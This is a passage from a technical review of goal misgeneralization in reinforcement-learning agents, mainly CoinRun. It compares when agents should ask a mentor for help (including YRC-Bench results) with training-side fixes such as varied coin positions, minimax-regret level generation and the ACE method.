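Plaut acknowledges that Heuristic works only because reaching the wall is neutral in CoinRun. The agent loses time by pursuing the proxy goal, but the mentor can still collect the coin afterwards. An agent with a harmful proxy goal is more worrying, because help that arrives after it reaches that goal may be useless.

Harm can also build up gradually. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that must visit colored spheres in the right order and learns in training to follow an expert that does so. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept following it as negative reward accumulated, even though it could observe that reward. The agent had no mentor to ask. If it had asked with a probability of 0.005 per step, it would have waited 200 steps on average, with losses mounting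 throughout. Even a late handover would have prevented further losses, whereas no handover can undo a fatal mistake.

To test the fatal case, Plaut suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies when it achieves the wrong goal. The agenda lists this as possible future work, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The base agent would not need new training, because the coin is next to the wall on standard levels. The level would normally end before touching the wall could kill the agent, so the two goals would remain as hard to tell apart as before.

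The effect on each method can be estimated from the same 100 levels, with the hard ones now ending in death at step 100. The estimate assumes that the mentor always gets the coin if it takes over before then, and that it never touches the wall. A real mentor might need retraining to avoid the wall, since one trained with a harmless wall had no reason to do so.

| When the agent asks | Handovers, harmless wall | Coins, harmless wall | Handovers, fatal wall | Coins, fatal wall |
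|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Random, on 30% of levels | 30 | 86 | 30 | 86 |
| Heuristic, $q = 0.005$ | 41 | 100 | 29 | 88 |
| Timer at step 200 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| On touching the wall | 20 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| On passing a misplaced coin | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

Random keeps its 86 coins because the mentor plays the chosen levels from the start. Heuristic loses most of its advantage. It has handed over only 39% of the hard levels by step 100, compared with 26% of the easy ones by step 60. It rescues about 8 levels with 29 handovers, while Random would rescue about 6 with the same number. Heuristic keeps this small lead because the hard levels are slightly longer.

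The timer becomes useless, and shortening it would not easily fix the problem. On training levels the coin is at the wall, so the agent normally takes as long to succeed as it does to reach the wall. A timer long enough to avoid interrupting ordinary successes will usually go off too late.

For maximum probability, the outcome depends on how far the agent is from the wall when its action probabilities begin to change. If they change only after it has arrived, the agent dies before it can ask, and the advantage over Random should disappear. If they change when a bare wall comes into view, the mentor may still have a few steps to turn back. The critic in Langosco and colleagues' agent reacted to the end of the level but not discernibly to the coin, which is some reason for pessimism, although the action probabilities could behave differently. The same reasoning applies to the maximum logit.

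An ensemble would have a similar problem if all its networks had learned to run right. Deep SVDD on internal features might lose less than the other signals, because in the 2024 experiment its requests came throughout the level and fewer of them depended on the agent surviving at the wall. It could overtake maximum probability, which relied on late requests, without getting any better at detecting the coin.

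The scoring would also need some thought, because death earns 0, like any other miss. The base agent in the example would therefore average 8 whether the wall was harmless or fatal. A penalty of 10 for dying at the wall would lower that average to 6. With the same number of handovers, Heuristic would then average about 7.6 and Random about 7.2. Each rescue would raise the total by 20 points instead of 10, so the return would reflect the damage that a well-timed request prevents.

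## A benchmark of help-seeking across 19 environments

Both CoinRun experiments used one game and one kind of change, so the uncertainty signals might have done badly only because a misplaced coin is unusually hard to detect. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the same signals in 19 environments. "YRC" stands for "yield and request control". At every step the agent either yields control to the mentor or keeps it, so the mentor may act for one step or many in a row.

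In this benchmark, the agent has no access to the mentor before testing. The designer must decide in advance when the agent will ask for help, using only the trained base agent and the training tasks. Danesh and colleagues impose this restriction because the mentor's time may be too expensive to use in training, and because an agent that has mastered its training tasks doesn't need a mentor for them.

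The first version of the paper, from February 2025, compares ten ways of deciding when to ask. Three are fixed rules: always ask, never ask, or toss a fair coin at every step. A fourth asks at random with an adjustable probability. Five more use the maximum logit, maximum probability, margin, entropy or energy, and the last is Deep SVDD. The paper also includes a skyline, trained with PPO on the test tasks with the mentor present. Deep SVDD and the skyline each have seven versions with different inputs, bringing the total to 23.

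### What changes between training and testing

The environments come from three existing collections:

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, puzzles on a grid | 3 | Small grids | Larger grids with longer routes or wider lava gaps |
| Procgen, video games that include CoinRun | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels |
| CLIPort, a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions | 5 | A fixed set of object shapes and colors | New shapes and colors |

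The agent's goal stays the same under all of these changes. In DoorKey, a MiniGrid puzzle, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a target square, and only the grid size changes, from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8. The hard Procgen levels have more complex terrain and less predictable hazards.

CoinRun follows the same pattern. Duo's *Train an Agent Using PPO*, a tutorial for software that a co-author of the benchmark later released, trains the base agent on easy CoinRun levels and the mentor on hard ones. The coin is at the far end in both, so an agent that has learned to "move right" instead of "get the coin" does just as well. It fails by falling into a chasm or running into a saw.

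CLIPort comes closest to testing for a misdirected goal, because its robot arm can skillfully put a block into a bowl of the wrong color. But the written instruction specifies the right bowl, and the robot struggles because it has never handled that color or shape before. In CoinRun with a misplaced coin, by contrast, the agent receives nothing that specifies the goal.

The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether agents ask for help when they lack skill, whereas Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent asks when it is skillfully pursuing the wrong goal. Lack of skill should be easier to detect, because harder terrain changes much more of the screen than a misplaced coin does, and an agent facing an unfamiliar gap may spread its probability over several actions. A signal that fails on this benchmark is therefore unlikely to detect a misplaced coin, and even one that succeeds might not.

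### Putting a price on help

Unlike the 2024 CoinRun experiment, the benchmark charges the agent for help. Let $\bar G$ be the mentor's mean return when it plays the test tasks alone, and $\bar T$ the mean number of steps it takes. On every step on which the mentor acts, the agent's reward $R$ falls to

$$r = R - \alpha\,\frac{\bar G}{\bar T}.$$

The fraction $\bar G/\bar T$ is the mentor's reward per step, and the user sets the penalty for asking by choosing $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$, asking for help carries no penalty. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that always asks loses about as much reward as the mentor collects, so it scores about zero.

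Suppose the base agent averages 8.3 and the mentor 9.5. With some method for asking, the agent averages 9.0 before charges, and the mentor acts for a number of steps equal to 20% of $\bar T$. The charge is then $0.2 \times 9.5\,\alpha = 1.9\,\alpha$. The help adds 0.7 points, so it raises the net score only while $\alpha$ is below $0.7/1.9$, or about 0.37. Below about 0.07, the net score would be higher still if the mentor took every step.

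Users will value a mentor's time differently, so Danesh and colleagues measure each method at six prices and compute the area under the curve of return against price. The table below compares the three options in the example. Its last row divides the area by the range of prices to give the average return over that range.

| Price ($\alpha$) | Never ask | Ask as in the example | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
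| 1/6 | 8.30 | 8.68 | 7.92 |
| 2/6 | 8.30 | 8.37 | 6.33 |
| 3/6 | 8.30 | 8.05 | 4.75 |
| 4/6 | 8.30 | 7.73 | 3.17 |
| 5/6 | 8.30 | 7.42 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 8.30 | 7.10 | 0 |
| Average height | 8.30 | 7.89 | 3.96 |

Never asking does best overall, even though asking is better at the two lowest penalties for asking. A method can avoid this loss by using a different policy for each penalty. The methods in the benchmark apparently do this, since Danesh and colleagues evaluated more than 2,600 policies, and 23 methods in 19 environments at six penalties make 2,622.

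Even so, the measure is not very informative about help when the base agent is already good. A method that asked for help as in the example at the two lowest penalties for asking, and never asked at the other four, would have an average height of 8.35, only 0.05 more than an agent that never asks. The area distinguishes methods much better when the base agent does far worse than the mentor.

The penalty also depends on the number of steps the mentor takes, not on its share of the steps in a level. Suppose the mentor needs 60 steps on average to finish a level. If a base agent is stuck for 1,000 steps and the mentor chooses a fifth of its actions, the penalty covers 200 steps and comes to about $31.7\,\alpha$, which exceeds the coin's 10 points when $\alpha$ is above about 0.32. If the agent had handed over control once and the mentor had finished in 60 steps, the penalty would have been $9.5\,\alpha$.

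The formula has no term for the effort of switching, so it penalizes ten separate borrowed actions no more than ten in a row. Duo's *Problem setting* adds an optional penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for each step on which control changes hands. This penalty would apply 20 times for ten separate borrowed actions, but only once for a handover that lasts the rest of the level. The software's CoinRun example sets $\beta$ to zero.

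### Choosing a threshold without a mentor

The best threshold depends on the price of help, on how often the base agent will fail and on how much the mentor can do about it. The designer cannot measure the last two in advance, so Danesh and colleagues simulate the test with stand-ins:

1. The training tasks stand in for the test tasks.
2. The base agent, which has mastered the training tasks, stands in for the mentor.
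3. A deliberately under-trained agent stands in for the base agent.

For MiniGrid and Procgen, they made the under-trained agent by halving the amount of PPO training. For CLIPort, they used a robot trained on 10 demonstrations instead of 100. They ran the pair on the training tasks with each candidate threshold and penalized help as in the real test. For example, if asking for help when confidence was below the 10th percentile scored 6.0 after penalties, the 20th percentile 6.8 and the 30th percentile 6.5, they would choose the 20th percentile. The base agent would then use that threshold in the real test.

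The simulation is useful only if it resembles the test. Ideally, the under-trained agent would do exactly as well on the training tasks as the base agent does on the test tasks, but matching the two in so many environments took too much computation. Danesh and colleagues instead required the under-trained agent's return on the training tasks to be at most half the base agent's return on those tasks and at most five times the base agent's return on the test tasks. The second limit is loose, since an under-trained agent that earns 4 points satisfies it even if the base agent earns only 0.8 on the test tasks.

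Danesh and colleagues excluded several environments that did not meet these limits, and observed that the simulation worked badly in many of them. The remaining 19 are therefore a favorable sample for judging this way of choosing thresholds. The designer also needs to know beforehand roughly how well the base agent will do in the test. The researchers consider this a minimal assumption, because nobody could predict the value of help without some idea of how much worse the agent will perform.

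Transferring the threshold between networks is another weakness. The candidate thresholds are percentiles of the under-trained agent's scores. If the base agent uses the same numerical value, as the description suggests, it may ask for help far too often or too rarely, because logits are not comparable between networks. For example, if the base agent's maximum logits are generally higher than the under-trained agent's, they will seldom fall below the threshold, and the base agent will almost never ask. Probability-based signals have a fixed range, but they can have this problem too, because a better-trained agent will often be more confident.

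The simulation has a deeper limitation for goal misgeneralization. The under-trained agent fails because it lacks skill, so the designer ends up with a threshold suited to that kind of failure. The coin is at the wall in every training level, so the base agent that plays the mentor may itself be pursuing the wall, and its advice would still look perfect in the simulation.

### No method wins reliably

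In the February 2025 results, no method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. If ten equally good methods had split the 19 first places by chance, the top method would usually have won at least 4. Winning 3 is therefore no evidence that a method is better than the rest, and the benchmark gives a designer little reason to pick any one signal for a new environment.

Methods that used the simulation to set a threshold or a probability ranked first in 14 of the 19 environments, which Danesh and colleagues present as evidence that the simulation works. In the other five, one of the three fixed rules did best. These rules use no input and need no tuning.

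Asking at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, which surprised the team. The simulation tunes the probability, so the random policy can ask less often when the penalty for asking is higher, but it has no information about the current step. When a method that uses a signal to decide when to ask does worse than this policy, either the signal is no better than chance at identifying when to ask, or a badly chosen threshold keeps the agent from benefiting from it.

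The comparison between action-based signals and Deep SVDD needs more caution, because Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with its software's default settings and did not tune it for these tasks. In the February 2025 version, they count 10 environments, mostly games and robot tasks, in which the action-based signals did significantly better. They conclude that simple signals often suffice when a change mainly affects the agent's behavior rather than the look of the environment.

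The two descriptions of the Deep SVDD rule also contradict each other. In the main text, the agent asks for help when its observation is far from the center of the training data, but in the appendix it asks when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would be for the most familiar observations. This may be an error in the write-up, like the reversed sign in the paper's definition of the energy score. If the code contained the same error, the result would not measure how well Deep SVDD detects unfamiliar situations.

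Some signals did come close to the skyline. The maximum logit matched it in DoorKey, and the action-based signals did not differ significantly from it in Climber, a Procgen game. In LavaGap, where stepping into lava is fatal, the margin and one version of Deep SVDD came closest. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the lava creates a sharp boundary between steps the agent is confident about and steps it is not. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

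In all five robot tasks, even the worst version of the skyline beat every other method. It scored 13.7% higher than the best signals at packing pairs of objects into boxes (0.83 versus 0.73), and its lead reached 40.3% at stacking blocks into a pyramid.

### What holds the methods back

A method can fall short because none of the policies it considers is good or because it picks the wrong one. Danesh and colleagues distinguish these causes by replacing one part of the method at a time.

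They first let each method choose its threshold on the real test tasks with the real mentor. Even with the best available threshold, the signals did little better in most environments, so a designer cannot expect to fix them by tuning the threshold.

Next, Danesh and colleagues replaced the thresholds with the skyline's way of generating policies, but again used the simulation to choose among them. Performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They infer that the existing methods consider too narrow a range of policies. A neural network can express a rule such as "ask near a ledge if an enemy is approaching", which is impossible when comparing one number with a threshold.

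However, the second replacement changes two things. The skyline uses a neural network where the other methods use a threshold, and it also learns from the test tasks and the mentor, which the other methods never see. Either change could explain the improvement. To separate them, researchers could train the same network on the simulation, with the under-trained agent asking the base agent for help. The benchmark's software supports this, and Danesh and colleagues list it as future work. If such a network did no better than a threshold, then the other methods would be lacking information about the test, not a more complex policy.

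In 15 of the 19 environments, skylines did better when they received the raw observation than when they received only the base agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to act alone does not develop useful information about its own uncertainty, at least in a form that is easy to extract. The difference was small in MiniGrid, whose observations are simple enough that the agent's features already capture most of what matters.

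This agrees with the 2024 CoinRun experiment, in which the skyline given images timed its requests by the coin and the one given internal features did not. The benchmark shows the same pattern in environments where the agent lacks skill. The base agent's features should at least represent the hazards in these environments, because avoiding them earned reward in training. But an agent can apparently represent a gap well enough to jump it without representing how likely it is to fall in.

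### CoinRun with harder levels

Choosing the threshold on the real test tasks clearly helped in only two games, CoinRun and a combat game called BossFight. In these games, the signals contained more usable information than a threshold chosen in simulation could capture. The simulation used easy levels and an under-trained agent, which was evidently a poor model of hard levels with the base agent.

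The later software provides some figures for this version of the game. Duo's *Train a Coordination Policy* trains a skyline on hard levels at a price of $\alpha = 0.4$, and Duo's *Quickstart* describes a simpler run for comparison:

| | Skyline | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| Return before charges | 7.58 | 6.88 |
| Return after charges | 7.07 | 5.73 |
| Steps on which the mentor acts | 18% | 36% |
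| Average length of a level | 63 steps | 73 steps |

After subtracting penalties for asking, the skyline leads by 1.34 points. About half of that lead comes from collecting more coins and half from asking less. Each figure is an average over 256 levels, with a margin of error of a little over half a point, so chance could explain the difference in coins alone but not the full lead. The score for each run is its best test result so far, which makes both runs look slightly better than they would on fresh levels.

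It is unclear what kind of agent the skyline outperformed. The guide calls the comparison run random, but the run's log lists a threshold of −1.98, which a random policy would not need. This would fit an agent that asks for help when its negative entropy is low, since negative entropy for 15 actions lies between −2.71 and 0. If so, the agent used an uncertainty signal, yet it received twice the skyline's share of help and collected no more coins. If the run was random, the figures show only that well-timed requests are better than badly timed ones.

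Under either reading, we don't know how the signals would respond to a misplaced coin. The skyline presumably learned where the base agent tends to die, because agents that miss the coin on these levels do so by dying.

### Simulated and human mentors

For the grid puzzles and games, Danesh and colleagues trained mentors with PPO on the test tasks until they stopped improving. The mentors for the robot tasks are hand-written programs that follow rules guaranteed to succeed. All the mentors answer immediately and without fatigue.

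The main argument for simulated mentors is that the benchmark requires too many runs for human mentors to be practical. The evaluation uses 1,600 runs for each policy at each penalty for asking for help, so testing 2,622 policies at a single penalty takes about 4.2 million runs. At only ten seconds per run, a person would need more than 11,000 hours. Simulated mentors also make the comparison repeatable, since every method gets the same quality of help. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that these mentors may not reflect people's variability and cognitive biases.

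A near-perfect mentor simplifies the agent's decision because asking almost never makes things worse. The agent has to consider only whether it can handle the situation itself and the penalty for asking. With a fallible mentor, it should also consider whether the mentor can handle the situation. A signal computed from the base agent's uncertainty doesn't measure this, and the hardest levels are likely to be hard for both the agent and the mentor. A skyline trained with a fallible mentor could learn where that mentor tends to fail, so less reliable mentors might widen the gap between skylines and signals.

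Not every mentor built with these tools is close to perfect. Training on hard levels takes about eight times the resources of training on easy ones, according to OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*. Yet Duo trains its CoinRun mentor for 25 million steps on hard levels and the base agent for 15 million on easy levels. The charges in the skyline run also imply that the mentor earns about 0.11 points per step. If it finishes a level in about 65 steps, it averages only about 7 points out of 10.

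Varying the mentor's skill would show how much the results depend on it. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) does this for a related problem, in which a hand-built controller helps to train a policy that then outperforms it. The controllers are ordinary ones that a specialist could improve on, and the study repeats its tests with deliberately weakened versions. YRC-Bench could include the same check, because the competence of its simulated mentors is adjustable.

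The price formula would need care in such a test because it is based on the mentor's own return. A worse mentor automatically has a lower price, whereas a human mentor's hour costs the same whether or not the advice is good. If the mentor's average return fell from 9.5 to 8.5 and its episodes took just as long, the price of each step of help would fall by about 11%, but letting the mentor play everything would add only 0.2 points, instead of 1.2, to a base agent's 8.3.

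Human attention doesn't divide into steps either. A person asked to choose one jump must first look at the screen and work out what is happening, which may take longer than playing the rest of the level. Danesh and colleagues note that real costs can vary with time and context, while theirs are fixed. Khanh Nguyen and Tu Trinh, who both worked on the benchmark, have since continued with separate projects, Nguyen with the Duo software and Trinh with *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language-model agents ask a person for help when they should.

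In one respect, simulated mentors may understate how much a person could help. The mentor in YRC-Bench supplies only an action, and the base agent is unchanged when it regains control. A person could also explain that the goal is the coin, which would resolve the ambiguity for every later level if the agent could learn from the explanation.

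## Putting the extra information into learning instead

The agents in both CoinRun experiments forget everything the mentor shows them, so their need for help never falls. An ideal learner would need only one answer to settle whether the coin is the goal. To get closer to that, the agent has to update its policy based on the mentor's answers. The designer can also supply the missing information earlier by choosing training levels on which the proxy goal fails.

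### Agents that keep the answers

Imitation learning is the usual way to turn answers into a better policy. The agent stores each observation $x_i$ on which the mentor acted, together with the mentor's action $a_i$, and adjusts its policy $\pi$ to reduce the loss

$$-\sum_i \ln \pi(a_i\mid x_i).$$

If the policy gives the mentor's jump a probability of 0.05, that answer adds 3.0 to the loss. Once the probability rises to 0.95, the answer adds only 0.05.

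Copying works badly when all the stored observations come from the mentor's own play. The agent's first mistake takes it into a situation the mentor never reached, where it is likely to make another. *Memento No More* (2025) describes a standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. The agent plays, the mentor supplies the right actions for the states the agent reached, and the agent retrains on the old and new examples together. An agent that asks for help also collects the mentor's answers in situations it reached itself, but only where its uncertainty signal crosses the threshold.

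An experiment in *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) suggests how much an operator's corrections can help a robot learn. A robot arm had to stack two blocks and, in another task, put a block in a basket. One version trained on extra demonstrations that began from normal starting positions. Another trained on the same amount of corrections, in which an operator took over after the robot had missed a grasp, dropped a block or placed one badly. The corrections led to an average success rate 7.0 percentage points higher. However, the robot's goal was never ambiguous and it did not request the corrections, which addressed a shift toward states that its own errors had created.

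In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the mentor's involvement fall to zero during training. They divide each attempt into blocks of 100 steps and randomly choose whether the mentor or the learner plays each block. The learner imitates the mentor on the mentor's blocks and learns from reward on its own blocks. The probability of choosing the mentor rises when the mentor's blocks earn more reward than the learner's by a set margin, and otherwise falls. Without the margin, the mentor kept some control on 13 of 25 simulated movement tasks, even after the learner had caught up.

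A learner can outperform a poor mentor this way. In one test, the learner had to cross a slippery frozen lake full of holes. The mentor planned its route without allowing for slips and never reached the goal, but the learner reached it in 98.5% of attempts. It also mattered that the mentor was consulted in states the learner reached itself. When a learner first copied the mentor and then practiced alone, its performance collapsed on three of nine grid puzzles. Affinita and colleagues credit their random blocks with avoiding this.

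They count time steps, not requests, but their mentor clearly supplies many actions. In a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart, the mentor's share of control reached zero after 2.2 million steps with the worst mentor and after 9.8 million with the best. If that share averaged 25% until then, the mentor supplied between about 550,000 and 2.5 million actions, which a program can do but a person can't.

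The method also relies on reward, which would make it misleading in CoinRun. On standard levels, a learner that only runs right earns as much as a mentor that seeks the coin, so the mentor's share would fall to zero while the goal remained ambiguous. The mentor's actions give the learner information about the goal only on levels where running right and seeking the coin require different actions. Affinita and colleagues did not test a shift to such levels.

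### Asking about a feature of the goal

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) comes closer to the problem of an ambiguous goal. In its example, a robot learns from a person's demonstrations to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

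In their model, the reward for a path $\tau$ is a weighted sum of features $\phi_i$, such as the tilt of the cup and the distance to the laptop. The weights $\theta_i$ say how much each feature matters, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the person paid to it. The probability that the person demonstrates a given path is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right).$$

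If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its $\beta_i$ is zero and its weight drops out of the formula. All values of that weight then fit the demonstrations equally well, just as both goals fit the standard CoinRun levels.

The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this variation with simulations in which the feature did or did not matter to identify the features the person most likely neglected. Then it tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The person gives further demonstrations with that feature in mind, and the robot relearns its weights from the old and new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm. The robot recovered the intended reward significantly better with targeted questions than with random ones.

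In CoinRun, no uncertainty signal clearly beat asking at random at every step. One likely reason for the difference is that Merker and colleagues give their robot a list of features that might matter, with a language model's estimate of which ones do, while a PPO agent has no such list. Even if the agent had one, the robot's test would probably overlook the coin. On standard levels, every successful run ends beside both the coin and the wall, so neither distance varies at the end, and the robot takes low variation as a sign that the person was paying attention.

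### What a CoinRun agent might learn from its mentor

When Plaut wrote his agenda in early 2026, he knew of no study that used a mentor's demonstrations to reduce goal misgeneralization. None seems to have appeared since. He suggests starting with existing methods for learning from demonstrations and testing them on CoinRun.

In such an experiment, the timing of requests would affect what the agent learns as well as the immediate result. Suppose an agent asks the mentor for a single action on a random 10% of steps, and a misplaced coin is within reach for ten steps on each level. It would get an average of one answer near the coin per level, or about 1,000 over 1,000 levels, while an agent that asks only at the wall would get none there.

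Handing over at the wall has a different drawback. The mentor walks back to the left, so the agent stores many frames from the middle of the level with the instruction "go left". Its earlier training taught it to go right in similar frames. If it chooses each action from a single image and the coin is out of view, the image doesn't show whether it is heading toward the wall or back from it, so it might pace back and forth. A memory of recent frames would help, as would asking for help earlier.

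The agent also has to keep its old skills while it learns the new goal. In *RoboFailAtlas*, half of each training mixture came from the original demonstrations. A CoinRun agent could similarly mix the mentor's answers with its own successful runs on standard levels, which fit both the intended goal and the proxy.

It is unclear how many answers from the mentor an agent would need. The ideal learner needs only one because it already has both goals as candidates. A network that has only learned to run right may first have to learn to represent a coin away from the wall, and then learn how to respond to it.

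### Varying the coin's position in training

Training on varied levels requires no mentor. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed in how many of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. They then measured how often each agent missed the coin but reached the end of a shifted level. This rate was highest with no random coins, dropped sharply when 2% of levels had one, and fell further with more. Two percent of the 100,000 training levels is 2,000 levels, or about 4 million of the 200 million time steps if levels take about equally long. That is far more experience than a person could supply by answering questions.

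Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. In every training level, they placed it at random within a stretch at the right-hand end, in steps of 10% of the level's length. A stretch of 20% allows only about three horizontal positions, yet agents trained with it collected coins anywhere in the level, including the left-hand 80%, where they had never seen one. The training levels only had to break the link between the coin and the wall, without covering every position the agent would meet later.

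Agents needed more variation in training for mazes than for the coin game. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents to find cheese placed in a region at the top right corner of a maze, and made the region larger for each successive agent. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. One plausible reason is that an agent heading for the corner still gets close to cheese a few squares away, so it loses little reward. In the coin game, an agent that runs past the coin can miss it.

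A designer may also fail to vary a condition in training because it changes only after the agent succeeds. In Shah and colleagues' grid world, an agent earns reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on 25-step attempts, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step attempts, this agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step attempts behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step attempts.

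That fix is easy for a designer who knows that the length of an attempt matters. But Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions stay fixed throughout any training, such as the absence of a major world war or the low price of clean water in developed countries. Designers can't vary all of them, and nobody knows what fraction would lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal if they changed.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

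Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduce the need for foresight by having a second program look for levels on which the agent does badly. Their measure is regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the intended return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training optimizes for the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels, while minimax-regret training optimizes for the lowest regret on whichever mix is worst for the agent. Suppose one level in 1,000 distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, and an agent loses 0.8 points on each of those levels. Its average loss is 0.0008, which ordinary training may never correct. If an adversary chooses only those levels, the average loss rises to 0.8.

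Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this rules out goal misgeneralization if the training succeeds. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If an agent's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero, its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in deployment. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that sees only part of a level, as in CoinRun, because some regret may then be unavoidable.

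Real adversaries are less thorough. The simpler of the two in the study samples levels from the training mix, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and has the agent replay them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels. The team tested both in three grid worlds and compared them with ordinary training as distinguishing levels became rarer:

| Grid world | Intended goal and proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
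|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese; reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese; reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests; collect keys | About 10% |

In the first grid world, every version of the adversary needed 1% or less. The best version combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return. It prevented goal misgeneralization in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share the team tried, down to one level in 100,000.

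Outside small grids, it is rarely possible to calculate the best possible return on a level exactly. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. In the keys-and-chests world, this made ACCEL do worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare on the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom did well on them by chance. This made the estimate of the best return too low, so the adversary overlooked those levels.

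When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to replay. ACCEL could still prevent the problem, but only if its edits could create such levels. In CoinRun, those edits would need to be able to move the coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on the unusual levels the adversary finds. That assumption is reasonable for the coin but less so for Plaut's coffee robot. If a simulator contains vases but its designer never thought to penalize breaking one, a robot that smashes vases on the way to the coffee machine has no measured regret. Nothing then leads the adversary to show the robot more vases.

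### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

If designers could predict the proxy, they would know what to vary. Brown and Young tried to predict what their maze agents would pursue from the objects the agents had trained on. They first checked that each agent's preferences were stable enough to predict. For each agent, they gave every object a score and used the scores to predict the agent's choices between held-out pairs of objects. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of these pairs.

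The predictions come from a model in which every color and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, and more salient features get a larger share of the increase. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally salient. An agent trained on a red cross then values red at 2 and crosses at 2. If it next trains on a red ring, the ring already has a value of 2 because it is red, so only 2 more is added. Red rises to 3 and rings only to 1, whereas rings would have reached 2 without the first stage. This matches the pattern Brown and Young observed, in which the agent learned less about a new feature when it appeared with one the agent already valued.

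The full model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, which the researchers fitted to the preferences of 298 agents. It predicted better than the simpler versions they tried, including one that used only the last stage of training. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

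By the same arithmetic, if "coin" and "right-hand end" always occur together, the model would divide the target between them in proportion to the square of their salience. If the right-hand end is three times as salient, it would get 3.6 of the 4 points and the coin would get 0.4. This is an extrapolation, because Brown and Young studied colors and shapes, not positions, and used one kind of network in one kind of maze. A designer would also have to list the candidate features and train several similar agents to measure each feature's salience.

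### Learning from shifted levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues, at the company Aligned AI, let their agent see shifted levels but gave it no rewards there. Their algorithm, ACE, first learned which situations earned reward in standard levels. The agent then explored 50 shifted levels, mostly by moving right, and saved the first 50 time steps of each. From these steps, at most 2,500 in total, ACE produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

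ACE belongs to a family of methods that train several models to fit the same data while making them differ. New unlabeled data can reveal where the models disagree. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how it arrived at these two candidates or how reliably it would find the right ones in another game.

A person then chose between two pictures, one for each candidate. The agent practiced on shifted levels for 100,000 time steps, with the chosen function as its reward. A second version, called prudent, skipped the question and practiced on the average of the two functions. The team tested the agents on 50,000 shifted levels:

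| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Advantage over blind rightward movement |
|---|---|---|
| Blind rightward movement | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE, no question | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, one question | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The ACE agent turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. In another level, it jumped straight to a coin near some monsters, while the standard agent stayed stuck on the left. The ACE agent still missed the coin on 28% of levels. Some of these misses may be due to too little training, since it had only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training.

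The single question accounted for 6.28 of the 16.20 points. It is the closest any CoinRun experiment has come to the ideal learner's single question, because the agent applied the answer to every later level. The prudent version tried to satisfy both goals without an answer, which is possible when an agent can visit the wall and still go back for the coin. This approach would not work for the vase, because the robot can't both break it and leave it whole.

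### What the designer has to know beforehand

Each of these approaches replaces the mentor's running advice with something the designer must have at a particular time:

| Approach | What the designer needs | Source of information about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training levels | Knowledge of which feature to vary | Reward on the varied levels |
| Minimax-regret training | A way to generate distinguishing levels, even rare ones | Reward on the levels the adversary finds |
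| Predicting the learned goal | A list of features and many similar agents to study | The designer, who compares the prediction with the intended goal |
| ACE | Shifted levels that the agent can explore safely | One human choice, or none in the prudent version |
| Learning from requested answers | A mentor, and an agent that asks in time | The mentor's actions |

Asking for help is a poor substitute for varying the right feature in training when designers can do that. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels takes none of a mentor's time in deployment. Minimax-regret training is preferable when designers suspect that a simulator contains revealing situations but don't know which ones, provided the reward is correct in those situations.

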